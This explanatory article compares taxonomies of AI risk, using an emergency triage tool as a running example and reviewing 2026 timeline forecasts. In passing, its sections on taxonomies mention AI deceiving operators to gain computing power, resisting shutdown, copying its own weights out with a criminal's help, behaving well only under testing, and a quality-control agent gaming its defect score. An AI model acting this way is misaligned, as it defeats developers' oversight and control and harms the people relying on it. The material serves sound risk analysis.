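# Kinds of AI risk: time horizon, source and systemic effect, and the limits of a single list

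## What is an AI risk, and what is a taxonomy of risks for?

An AI risk is a possibility of harm from the development or use of artificial intelligence. Such risks may have little else in common. Hospital software may send a very sick patient to the back of the queue. Criminals may use generated text and images to defraud people, employers may need fewer junior writers, and future systems may come to operate beyond anyone's control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews risks as varied as these. Governments initiated this synthesis of the science at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts guided it.

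People who want to act on AI risks have to sort them, and they will make mistakes early if they use "hazard", "harm" and "risk" interchangeably.

### Hazard, harm and risk in one emergency department

Patients often reach an emergency department faster than doctors can see them, so a nurse first judges how urgent each case is. Some hospitals now use software for part of this step, called triage. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* covers six studies from 2020 to 2025 of systems that help with documentation, predict urgency or support the triage decision itself. A hospital might rely on such a tool to order its queue, and the tool might rate some urgent patients as able to wait, an error clinicians call under-triage.

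A hazard is a thing or condition that can cause harm, here the tool's tendency to make that error. Exposure is the presence of people or property where the hazard can reach them, here the patients whose place in the queue depends on the tool. Vulnerability means the characteristics that make those people, or the department treating them, more susceptible to harm. A patient whose infection worsens by the hour is more vulnerable than one with a sprained wrist, and any patient is more vulnerable in a department where nobody rechecks the queue. Harm is the injury itself, such as lasting organ damage after a three-hour wait. Risk is the possibility of that harm, described by its likelihood and severity.

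Disaster planners have long used exposure and vulnerability in this way. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* describes risk as the result of a hazard, such as a flood or earthquake, together with whatever makes people and places exposed and vulnerable to it. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk from an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area.

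Some invented figures show how the parts combine. Suppose the tool assesses 4,000 urgent patients a year and under-rates 5% of them, or 200. If a nurse rechecks the queue and catches 80% of these errors, 40 patients wait too long. If one in ten of those suffers lasting harm, the hospital should expect four such injuries a year. If the hospital drops the recheck to save money, the expected number rises to 20, even though the tool is no less accurate. With the recheck in place and twice as many patients, it would be eight.

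Real-world data on triage tools mostly measure the hazard rather than the harm that may follow. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found only four studies that met their criteria for evidence from real patients, all of them on tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, at least partly because the studies defined it differently, and none measured harm to patients directly. The highest figure comes from Finland, where Liu and colleagues counted 151 under-triaged patients among 877. They then reviewed 21 critical assessments individually and found none in which the error had compromised a patient's safety. The 17.2% figure therefore measures how often the hazard occurred, while the amount of harm depends on what happens to patients after triage.

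Hospitals without any such tool make mistakes too. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* gives reported mis-triage rates of 14.5% to 33% in emergency departments, even where staff use established triage scales. Mis-triage is a broader category than under-triage, so these figures are not directly comparable with the ones above. Before buying a tool, a hospital needs to know how much risk it would add or remove. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

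Writers on AI use these terms differently. The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as a potentially harmful event and an "AI incident" as an event that led to actual harm. The hazard in the hospital, by contrast, is a condition that is present even on quiet nights. Bengio and colleagues use "vulnerability" only for a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

### Misuse, malfunction, misalignment and loss of control

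General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many kinds of task in many settings, such as the models behind chatbots. A hospital's triage tool may run on one of these, or it may be software that only does triage. Patients also ask general models at home how urgently they need care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians and presented under 16 different conditions. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports much lower rates in a different test, on respiratory cases. ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 under-triaged between 4.7% and 13.3% of all cases, and between 8% and 22% of high-risk cases. The high-risk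 figures matter more because those patients have the most to lose.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write scam messages. Malfunction is harm from a system that fails or acts in ways its developers and users did not intend, as in the case of the under-rated patient.

Misalignment is a system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. If engineers trained the triage tool to shorten the average wait, it might learn to prioritise quick, minor cases over slow, serious ones, and so competently do something nobody wanted. On these definitions, misalignment is one kind of malfunction, while others, such as a server crash, involve no goal.

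Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. A hospital that can switch off its AI tool and go back to paper has not lost control in this sense, however badly the tool performs.

### Lists, rankings, hierarchies and dimensions

Suppose the hospital's managers write down everything that could go wrong with the tool: under-triage, theft of patient records, an outage on a busy night, nurses who lose the habit of judging for themselves. The result is an unordered list that serves as a reminder. Many organisations turn such a list into a risk register by adding each risk's priority, the person responsible and a plan for reducing it.

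To rank the risks, the managers need a common scale. Suppose under-triage injures four patients every year, while an outage that injures 200 happens once in 50 years. Both average four injuries a year. Managers who go by the average will rank them equally, but those who most fear a night when the whole department collapses will put the outage first. Either ranking depends on a rule for weighing likelihood against severity, which somebody has to choose.

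A hierarchy groups entries into classes and those classes into larger ones, like folders on a computer. *Annex III* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is a hierarchy. It lists uses of AI that count as high-risk under eight headings, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Triage of emergency patients comes under essential services, in the same item as software that dispatches ambulances. The headings, which start with biometrics and end with the courts, are not ranked by severity.

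A classification by dimensions answers the same questions about every risk, and each question is a dimension. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk occurs before or after the system goes into use. Each question also allows the answer "other", which makes three answers per question and 27 possible combinations. A reader can pull out all the intentional risks, or all those that occur before a system goes into use, without reclassifying them.

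In a hierarchy, later questions can depend on earlier answers. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, built a tree for AI harms that reach a whole society. One branch holds the cases in which no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology. They ask what the creators intended only on the other branches, because unconnected companies have no shared intention. This flexibility is useful, but it means that two risks on different branches may not have been classified using the same questions. A classification by dimensions applies the same questions to every risk, so it can use only questions that make sense for all of them.

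### What makes a taxonomy useful

A taxonomy is a classification with stated rules for assigning each risk to a class. Its classes are exhaustive if every risk falls into at least one of them, and mutually exclusive if no risk falls into more than one. Dividing risks by a question that always has a clear yes-or-no answer makes the classes both exhaustive and mutually exclusive. Safety engineers use such questions in fault tree analysis. They start from the failure they want to avoid and divide the possible routes to it by testing one condition after another. If the branches at each step cover every possibility, so do the end points taken together.

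A taxonomy can easily be exhaustive without being useful, though. Critch and Russell give the example of an analysis based on whether the day of the month is a prime number. Its two classes cover every case but are uninformative, since a patient whom the tool under-rates on the 13th needs the same protection as one on the 14th. Critch and Russell consider a taxonomy useful only so far as it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. If the hospital instead sorted its triage errors by whether a nurse saw the patient after the tool gave its rating, the two classes would still be exhaustive. But errors where a nurse saw the patient would point to how nurses treat the tool's advice, and errors where no nurse did would point to how many nurses are on shift.

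Adding a class for leftovers is another easy way to make a scheme exhaustive. When Slattery and colleagues sorted risks by who or what causes them, 21% went under "other", either because the original descriptions were unclear or because people and AI systems produced the harm together. Using "other" for these risks seems better than forcing them into a class that doesn't fit. But a scheme that put most risks under "other" would provide little information about them, even though it would be exhaustive.

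Classes that don't overlap matter most when someone wants to count risks or divide up responsibility for them. If "privacy" and "security" both include stolen patient records, a hospital may count one theft twice, or two departments may each leave it to the other. Overlap causes few problems for a reader who only wants to find things, and Slattery and colleagues allow it in a second classification, by type of harm.

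Lawmakers can less easily accept overlap between categories. Triage software is on the EU's list of high-risk uses, but it may also be a medical device, and AI in medical devices can count as high-risk through a separate product route. As Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidance assigns triage software to the product route if it meets that route's conditions. The route affects when high-risk duties start, which is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for medical devices.

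Shared classes also help people notice when they are talking about different things. In Slattery and colleagues' example, "privacy" may mean protection from a model that leaks personal details from its training data, or freedom from government surveillance. An engineer might fix the leak without reducing the surveillance.

### Three questions for one triage tool

Three distinctions between AI risks bear on what to do about them: when the harm is expected, where it originates, and whether its effect is direct or systemic. A risk's time horizon is how far off the harm is. This differs from the timing question that Slattery and colleagues ask, since a fault that enters during development may hurt someone years later. The source of harm may be the system's own behaviour or what people do with the power it gives them. An effect is direct if someone can trace the harm from a particular system or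 act to particular victims. It is systemic if the harm arises from the connections among many actors and systems, or if it changes how a whole economy or society works. EU law uses "systemic" in another sense, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

The harm to the patient whom the tool sent to the back of the queue is near-term, because hospitals could buy such a tool today and the injury would follow within hours. It comes from the system's behaviour, since nobody set out to hurt anyone. It is also direct, because an investigator could, at least in principle, follow the records from one rating to one patient. Knowing one of these answers does not determine the others. The table starts with this risk and then changes one answer at a time.

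| Risk | When is the harm expected? | Where does it originate? | Direct or systemic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool under-rates an urgent patient, who waits too long | Soon | The system's behaviour | Direct |
| An intruder alters the tool so that a chosen patient waits too long | Soon | What a person does with the system | Direct |
| Hundreds of hospitals share the tool, and one faulty update disrupts emergency care across a country | Soon | The system's behaviour | Systemic |
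| A future version prescribes drugs without a doctor's approval and gives one patient a fatal dose | Later | The system's behaviour | Direct |

The remedies differ with the answers. Better testing of the tool might have saved the first patient, and better protection against intruders might have saved the second. A hospital can correct its own queue but can do little about a whole country's dependence on one supplier. The version that does not exist yet has no accident records, so anyone who wants to prevent that death has to work from forecasts and experiments.

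Real cases may not fit neatly into the rows of a table. There is no natural boundary between "soon" and "later". If a nurse saw the patient, doubted the tool's rating and let it stand, the harm came from both the tool and the nurse. Even a direct effect can be hard to see. A tool that under-rates one group of patients slightly more often than the rest injures particular people, but the pattern would be visible only in a comparison between groups. The four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed include no comparison of the tool's accuracy across social or demographic groups.

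## How do existing classifications divide AI risks, and do they agree?

Researchers, companies and governments have published dozens of classifications of AI risks. These overlap a good deal but differ on where some well-known risks belong and whether to include others. Much of the difference arises because their authors ask different questions about a risk or leave out harms below a certain size. Slattery and colleagues compared 74 documents. Their AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain, is a public database of risks that other authors have described.

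### From 74 documents to one database

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched for English-language documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. They searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. References they followed up and suggestions from experts brought the total to 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from each decision and moved likely matches up the queue.

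With the software, the researchers avoided reading 9,343 of the records, but they nearly missed an important paper. They had picked four key papers to check the search, and one was still several thousand places down the queue when their other conditions for stopping were met. They switched to a different ranking model, which placed the paper among the first two records. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, then added 31 more suggested by experts by December 2025.

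All but five of the documents in the collection appeared after 2020, 26 are preprints, and 27 don't define what kind of AI they are about. Slattery and colleagues left out schemes that cover only one sector, place or type of risk, so the collection would not include a classification of risks in medical diagnosis.

They copied all 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from these documents. Each entry is a heading in a document, and the same risk can appear many times under different names. The percentages that follow therefore measure how much attention authors have given to a kind of risk, not how often the harm happens.

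To sort the entries, the team took an existing taxonomy, tried it on a sample, changed the categories to fit whatever was left out, and repeated this until the categories were stable. They did this twice, because some authors had described how risks arise and others the harms that result. They adapted the causal taxonomy from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which classifies dangerous AI systems by when and why they become dangerous. They adapted the domain taxonomy from a 2022 scheme for language models by Weidinger and colleagues, whose six areas of harm often had no place for failures of AI systems, attacks on them, or competition between developers.

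### Who or what causes the harm, and at what stage

The causal taxonomy described earlier classifies risks along the dimensions of cause, intention and timing. An outcome counts as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and deployment is when a system goes into use. Slattery and colleagues could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 entries this way. Most of the others lacked the necessary detail or turned out not to describe a risk.

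| Question | Share of entries | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Which entity causes the risk? | AI system 42%, human 38% | 21% |
| Is the outcome intentional? | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | About 30% |
| When does the risk occur? | After deployment 62%, before deployment 13% | 25% |

The near tie between AI systems and people partly reflects phrasing, because the coders followed each author's wording. One author might write that a hospital's triage tool makes biased decisions, which names the AI system as the cause. Another might describe the same case by writing that engineers trained the tool on unrepresentative records, which names people as the cause.

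The 35% of risks classed as intentional does not measure misuse, because the entity pursuing the goal can be an AI system. For example, a system that deceives its operators to gain more computing power could count as an intentional risk. Only entries with both a human cause and an intentional outcome come close to misuse.

Timing here refers to whether a risk arises before or after a system is deployed, not to how far in the future it lies. Unfair rejection by a hiring tool already in use and a future system's escape from human control after its release are both post-deployment risks, so the 62% figure is not evidence that authors care more about present harms than distant ones.

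Slattery and colleagues suggest that the focus on deployed systems could lead people to overlook dangers during development. But they add that the right balance would depend on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not study. The boundary between development and deployment is also not entirely clear, because developers keep retraining and updating models after release.

### Seven domains of harm

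The domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and targeted manipulation |
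| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentration of power; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

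A risk can belong to more than one domain, but the team counted each entry only in the domain where it fitted best. For example, a coder had to choose whether to put disinformation that someone produces with AI under misinformation or under malicious actors.

On average, a framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. More than three-quarters of the documents discuss failures of AI systems, and more than three-quarters discuss socioeconomic and environmental harm. Only 7% include multi-agent risks, in which AI systems interact and may collude, come into conflict or pass failures on to one another. Two documents (3%) discuss the welfare of AI systems that might be sentient.

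Slattery and colleagues kept adjusting their categories until every relevant entry had a place, so any single framework was likely to cover only part of the whole. Some authors also intended to discuss only language models. Covering a third of the subdomains is therefore less of a failing than it may seem. But a company that used one of these frameworks, picked at random, as a checklist would miss 16 of the 24 subdomains on average.

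One person coded each entry in the repository and took difficult cases to the team, but nobody has formally tested whether independent coders would sort the risks in the same way. The repository also has no information on how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. A hospital could use it as a checklist to find risks its managers had overlooked, but not to decide which to deal with first.

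### Three schemes with a narrower scope

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use includes scams and other crimes that rely on generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include loss of control and unreliable output, such as invented facts or faulty code. Systemic risks result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The two they cover are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

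These categories separate malicious use from malfunction by intent, but define systemic risks by how widely people use the technology. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny, counts as systemic because it comes under human autonomy. But a single nurse who accepts a wrong triage rating shows the same tendency, and the error that hurts the patient began as a malfunction.

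The 2026 edition is also narrower than the first edition (2025), which covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts as well. After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that policymakers face the hardest choices where scientific understanding is most limited, and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI, would consider the broader concerns.

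"Emerging" is a slightly misleading word for the risks that remain, since some of them, such as fraud with generated content, are already causing documented harm. The change of scope is also not evidence that bias or loss of privacy has become less serious, though someone who compared only the two tables of contents could easily think so.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) covers only events that could have devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and sorts them into four categories by cause. The first is malicious use. The second is an AI race, in which competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to AI. The third is organisational risks, which are accidents at the institutions that develop and run AI, such as the leak of a dangerous model. The paper compares these accidents to disasters like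 Chernobyl. The fourth is rogue AIs, which pursue goals of their own and which people struggle to control.

Sorting by cause groups harms that look quite different. Mass unemployment and autonomous weapons both appear under the AI race, because companies and armies alike fear losing to rivals that automate first. Sorting by cause also separates harms that look similar, such as different ways of losing control of AI. Deliberately releasing an uncontrollable AI agent would be malicious use, while a system that resists being shut down would be a rogue AI. Humanity could also lose effective control if businesses handed over so much work that people forgot how to run things themselves, which Hendrycks and colleagues discuss under the AI race.

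Google DeepMind's scheme is about precautions. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here a system that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They group risks according to what would help prevent them:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
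- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

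Shah and colleagues describe these areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. The definition of misuse also leaves out some deliberate harm, because it covers only uses that the developer objects to. A government that built a model to track dissidents and used it for that purpose would be harming people deliberately without misusing the model in this sense.

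Their work mostly concerns misuse and misalignment. They expect testing and other ordinary engineering practices to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely. Structural risks often require new norms or institutions, which a single developer can do little to create.

### Four risks in four schemes

The table shows where four much-discussed risks belong in each scheme. In the last column, the placements of job loss and biased decisions follow from Shah and colleagues' definitions.

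| Risk | Slattery and colleagues (domains) | Bengio and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Misuse |
| Job loss | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Systemic risks | AI race | Structural risks |
| Loss of control | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malfunctions | Mainly rogue AIs | Misalignment |
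| Biased decisions | Discrimination and toxicity | No place since the 2026 edition | No place | Mistakes or misalignment, but usually below the threshold of severity |

The schemes agree about biological weapons, where someone clearly intends the harm. All four include job loss, but for different reasons. A labour ministry that found it listed with inequality and worsening jobs might think first of support for workers. Hendrycks and colleagues trace it to competition, and their remedies for an AI race include safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. A government could reasonably do both, but might not think of both if it used only one scheme.

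The classifications disagree more substantially over loss of control. Bengio and colleagues class it as a malfunction, along with invented facts and faulty code. Shah and colleagues separate harm that a system causes knowingly from harm it causes by mistake, because the precautions differ. Testing can catch a mistake, but a system knowingly working against its developers may behave well during the test, so Shah and colleagues would also restrict and monitor it, much as a security team would treat an employee it didn't trust. Their distinction seems more useful to engineers, provided that engineers can tell what a system "knows". Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they use that word very broadly, to include a bias the model has learned as a kind of instinct.

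Under that broad usage, biased decisions could count as either a mistake or misalignment in their scheme. The question rarely comes up in practice, because one unfairly rejected loan is far less serious than the severe harm to humanity that Shah and colleagues write about. Hendrycks and colleagues have no category for biased decisions. Neither omission means that bias is unimportant, and Shah and colleagues explicitly describe the risks they leave out as important too. But a funder who took either scheme as a list of everything worth working on would spend nothing on bias.

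None of the four schemes sorts risks by how many years away the harm is.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists more than a dozen overviews of catastrophic or existential risks, including the last three in the table, and finds their choice of categories "fairly subjective". Some use two classes, sudden catastrophe and accumulating damage, while Critch and Russell use six, based on who is accountable.

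Chin instead proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether the model succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful, and whether the consequences reach people outside the activity. This makes the judgements more visible, but someone still has to make them. For example, Chin rates the consequences of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as "internalized", defined as mostly confined to those directly involved. But most victims of a deliberately released virus would have had no part in its release, so the opposite rating seems more natural.

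### Harms at work and in everyday use

Two studies from 2026 started with particular jobs and complaints, then checked whether established taxonomies covered what they found.

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, studied AI agents in the workplace, meaning systems that act towards goals with some independence. They took 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations and used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to generate 8,356 scenarios of what could go wrong if an agent did each task or helped a worker with it. They added 233 real incidents and documented failures, then extended an existing taxonomy until its 15 categories covered every scenario, incident and failure.

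They compared these categories with ten established classifications, including Slattery and colleagues'. Nine of the ten fully covered discrimination, but none fully covered operational failures or strategic failures, which harm the organisation that uses the agent. Eight did not cover operational failures at all. In one of the study's examples, a quality-control agent that earns a better score for each defect it detects could label every item defective and halt production.

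Whether this is a serious gap depends on who uses the classification. A regulator may not mind if a factory loses a day's output through its own carelessness. But an operational failure in an emergency department can injure patients, so a hospital would want it on the list.

Erroneous actions, such as misreading a situation or giving bad advice, were the largest category, at 30.6% of scenarios. Only two of the ten classifications fully covered these as failures in an agent's actions, while others treated them as general inaccuracy. Another 21.3% of scenarios concerned workers who lose their skills or stop checking the agent's output, and in 97% of those the agent assisted a worker rather than replacing one. Keeping a person involved may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems, if that person gradually loses the ability to notice errors.

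These percentages describe the output of a language model, not the frequency of problems in real workplaces. Forty-five workers each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation, giving an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5, but that only makes it likely that such things could happen. The comparison with other classifications was also somewhat one-sided, because La Malfa and colleagues measured the others against their own categories. When the comparison is reversed, their method looks weak on harms to society as a whole, which made up 0.4% of the scenarios even though seven of the ten classifications fully covered them. They attribute this to their focus on individual tasks.

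*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) classifies the AI harms that people complain about on Reddit. The researchers collected 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about harms from AI. The model then built a taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories from the posts, without starting from an existing scheme.

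Some of the resulting subcategories were more specific than anything in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. Delivery drivers and other gig workers complained that algorithms set their pay unpredictably. Office workers described the extra work they faced when employers adopted AI too early. Other people had discovered that a product was using their data to train models, and some were grieving AI companions that companies had discontinued or altered.

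Grief over a lost AI companion is also hard to place in the DeepMind scheme. Nobody misused the system, and it neither made a mistake nor worked against its developer. The harm isn't structural either, since the company could have prevented it by keeping the product running. Bengio and colleagues come closer when they discuss, under human autonomy, loneliness among users of companion apps, but that harm comes from using the companion rather than losing it.

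The Reddit posts are good evidence that certain harms exist, but poor evidence of how common they are. When researchers checked 50 posts that the language model had selected, 15 were not about harms from AI. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and 45% of the posts involved general frustration with a product.

The study also gives some idea of how consistently people classify such harms. Two researchers separately judged whether the language model had given each of 60 posts all, some or none of the right labels, and they agreed on 71.7% of them. Reddit posts are often vague, and entries in the AI Risk Repository may be easier to sort. Still, Slattery and colleagues have not yet run a test with independent coders, and disagreement on more than a quarter of these posts is a good reason to do so.

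Rowe and colleagues also found that their taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24 subdomains in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. It included cyberattacks but not the development of weapons. The dataset contained some posts on the missing subjects, but too few to justify a category, because people on Reddit write mostly about their everyday dealings with AI. A list of risks built from complaints alone would probably leave out biological weapons.

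## What do near-term and long-term mean for AI risks?

People use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe when an AI risk might occur, but also how advanced the AI must be, how good the evidence is, and how bad the outcome could be. A risk can be near-term in one of these senses and long-term in another, so two people who agree on every fact about it may still label it differently.

### Six questions behind two labels

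Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers in AI ethics and policy had defined the two terms. Some used a different criterion for each term. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for example, had defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. The first definition depends on the date and the second on the state of the technology, so if much more advanced AI arrived next year, its risks would be long-term by Brundage's definition even though they were only months away.

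Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- **Impacts:** whether it is with immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether the issue is well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether the concern is with harms of every size or mainly with very large ones.

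Each of these dimensions is a scale with many points between its ends. The first two are about time, while the other two are better understood as researchers' reasons for choosing one problem over another. The dimensions are also related, since studying the largest harms may require accepting more speculative evidence.

"Impacts" still combines two questions: when a harm begins and how long it lasts. Anyone who must act on a risk also needs to know when to start. The table applies the resulting six questions to three illustrative risks.

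| Question | Lending software unfairly refuses mortgages | Criminals use AI to shut down a hospital's computers | A future system prescribes a fatal dose to one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the harm begin? | Now | Now or soon | Later |
| How long does it last? | Possibly for generations | Days or weeks, though some patients may never recover | Permanently |
| How advanced must the AI be? | Today's systems are enough | Today's systems may be enough | More advanced than today's |
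| How certain is the evidence? | Fairly certain | Mixed | Speculative |
| How extreme is the outcome? | Serious for many families | Serious, with possible deaths | One death |
| When must action start? | Now | Now | Before hospitals adopt the system |

The mortgage refusals are a present harm with lasting effects. A family that cannot buy a house may have less to leave to its children, who may then have trouble buying houses of their own. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality, and how applications that collect a lot of data are changing people's expectations of privacy. They worry that researchers who treat long-term effects and advanced AI as the same subject neglect such questions. Researchers can also overlook questions about the years in between, such as what a particular industry will look like in five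 to ten years if current trends continue.

The fatal prescription is long-term in that it requires a system nobody has built yet, but it would kill one person. Someone who takes "long-term risk" to mean human extinction would greatly overestimate its scale.

### Yearly chances and lead times

Some risks have no expected date, only a chance of happening in any given year. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a constant 1% chance each year. The chance of avoiding it is 0.99 for one year and 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, for ten years, so the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 10%. Over thirty years, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Adding the yearly chances would give 30%, which is too high because it counts futures with two or more disasters more than once.

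A risk of 1% a year comes to about 4% over the four years a minister expects to spend in office, and about 55% over the life of a child born today who lives to 80. Neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes it well, because it is as likely this year as in any later one.

A constant yearly chance is not very plausible for AI, because both the systems and the safeguards keep changing. If the yearly chance started at 1% and doubled every year, the total would reach 28% after five years. If it halved every year, the total would stay below 2%. In this example, the direction of the trend matters far more than the first year's figure.

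The date of a harm also differs from the date by which someone has to act. If experts expect a harm in five years and its countermeasure takes six years to build, the work should have started a year ago, and starting today would leave a year without protection. A harm expected in twenty years with a two-year countermeasure leaves eighteen years before work has to start. Both calculations treat the forecast as exact. If "five years" is only the midpoint of the experts' estimates, there is an even chance that the harm comes sooner, which is a reason to start earlier.

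Prunkl and Whittlestone describe a dispute in which the two dates became confused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni objected in 2016, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. But as Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied, Bostrom had not claimed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem already. A survey about arrival dates can't settle that without an estimate of how long the work would take.

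### Labels that depend on forecasts

For a risk that requires more advanced AI, any estimate of when the harm will begin depends on a forecast of AI progress. Some prominent forecasts changed considerably during 2026.

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

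By August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a more demanding milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", would arrive before 2029. This milestone is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

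The main reason for the change was a report from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution had multiplied the pace by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of such a large effect by November at less than 4%.

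This is a weaker basis than it sounds, because outsiders cannot check the most important evidence, which Anthropic redacted. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors. Their estimates of when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, puts the chance of one arriving in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

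Naam's more basic objection, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real work than the forecasts assume, and that the gap widened between June and October. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. His objection is a good reason to doubt that higher scores will lead to automated research as quickly as Lifland and colleagues expect. It does not refute METR's finding, since METR studied a different company and measured the pace of progress by test scores.

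However, recent experience counts against assuming that slower forecasts are safer. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly.

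A much larger survey gives later dates for broader milestones. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the results of the latest AI Impacts survey of researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. The 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Their date for when it would be possible to automate every occupation was 56 years later, in 2098.

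| Forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company does better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2042 |
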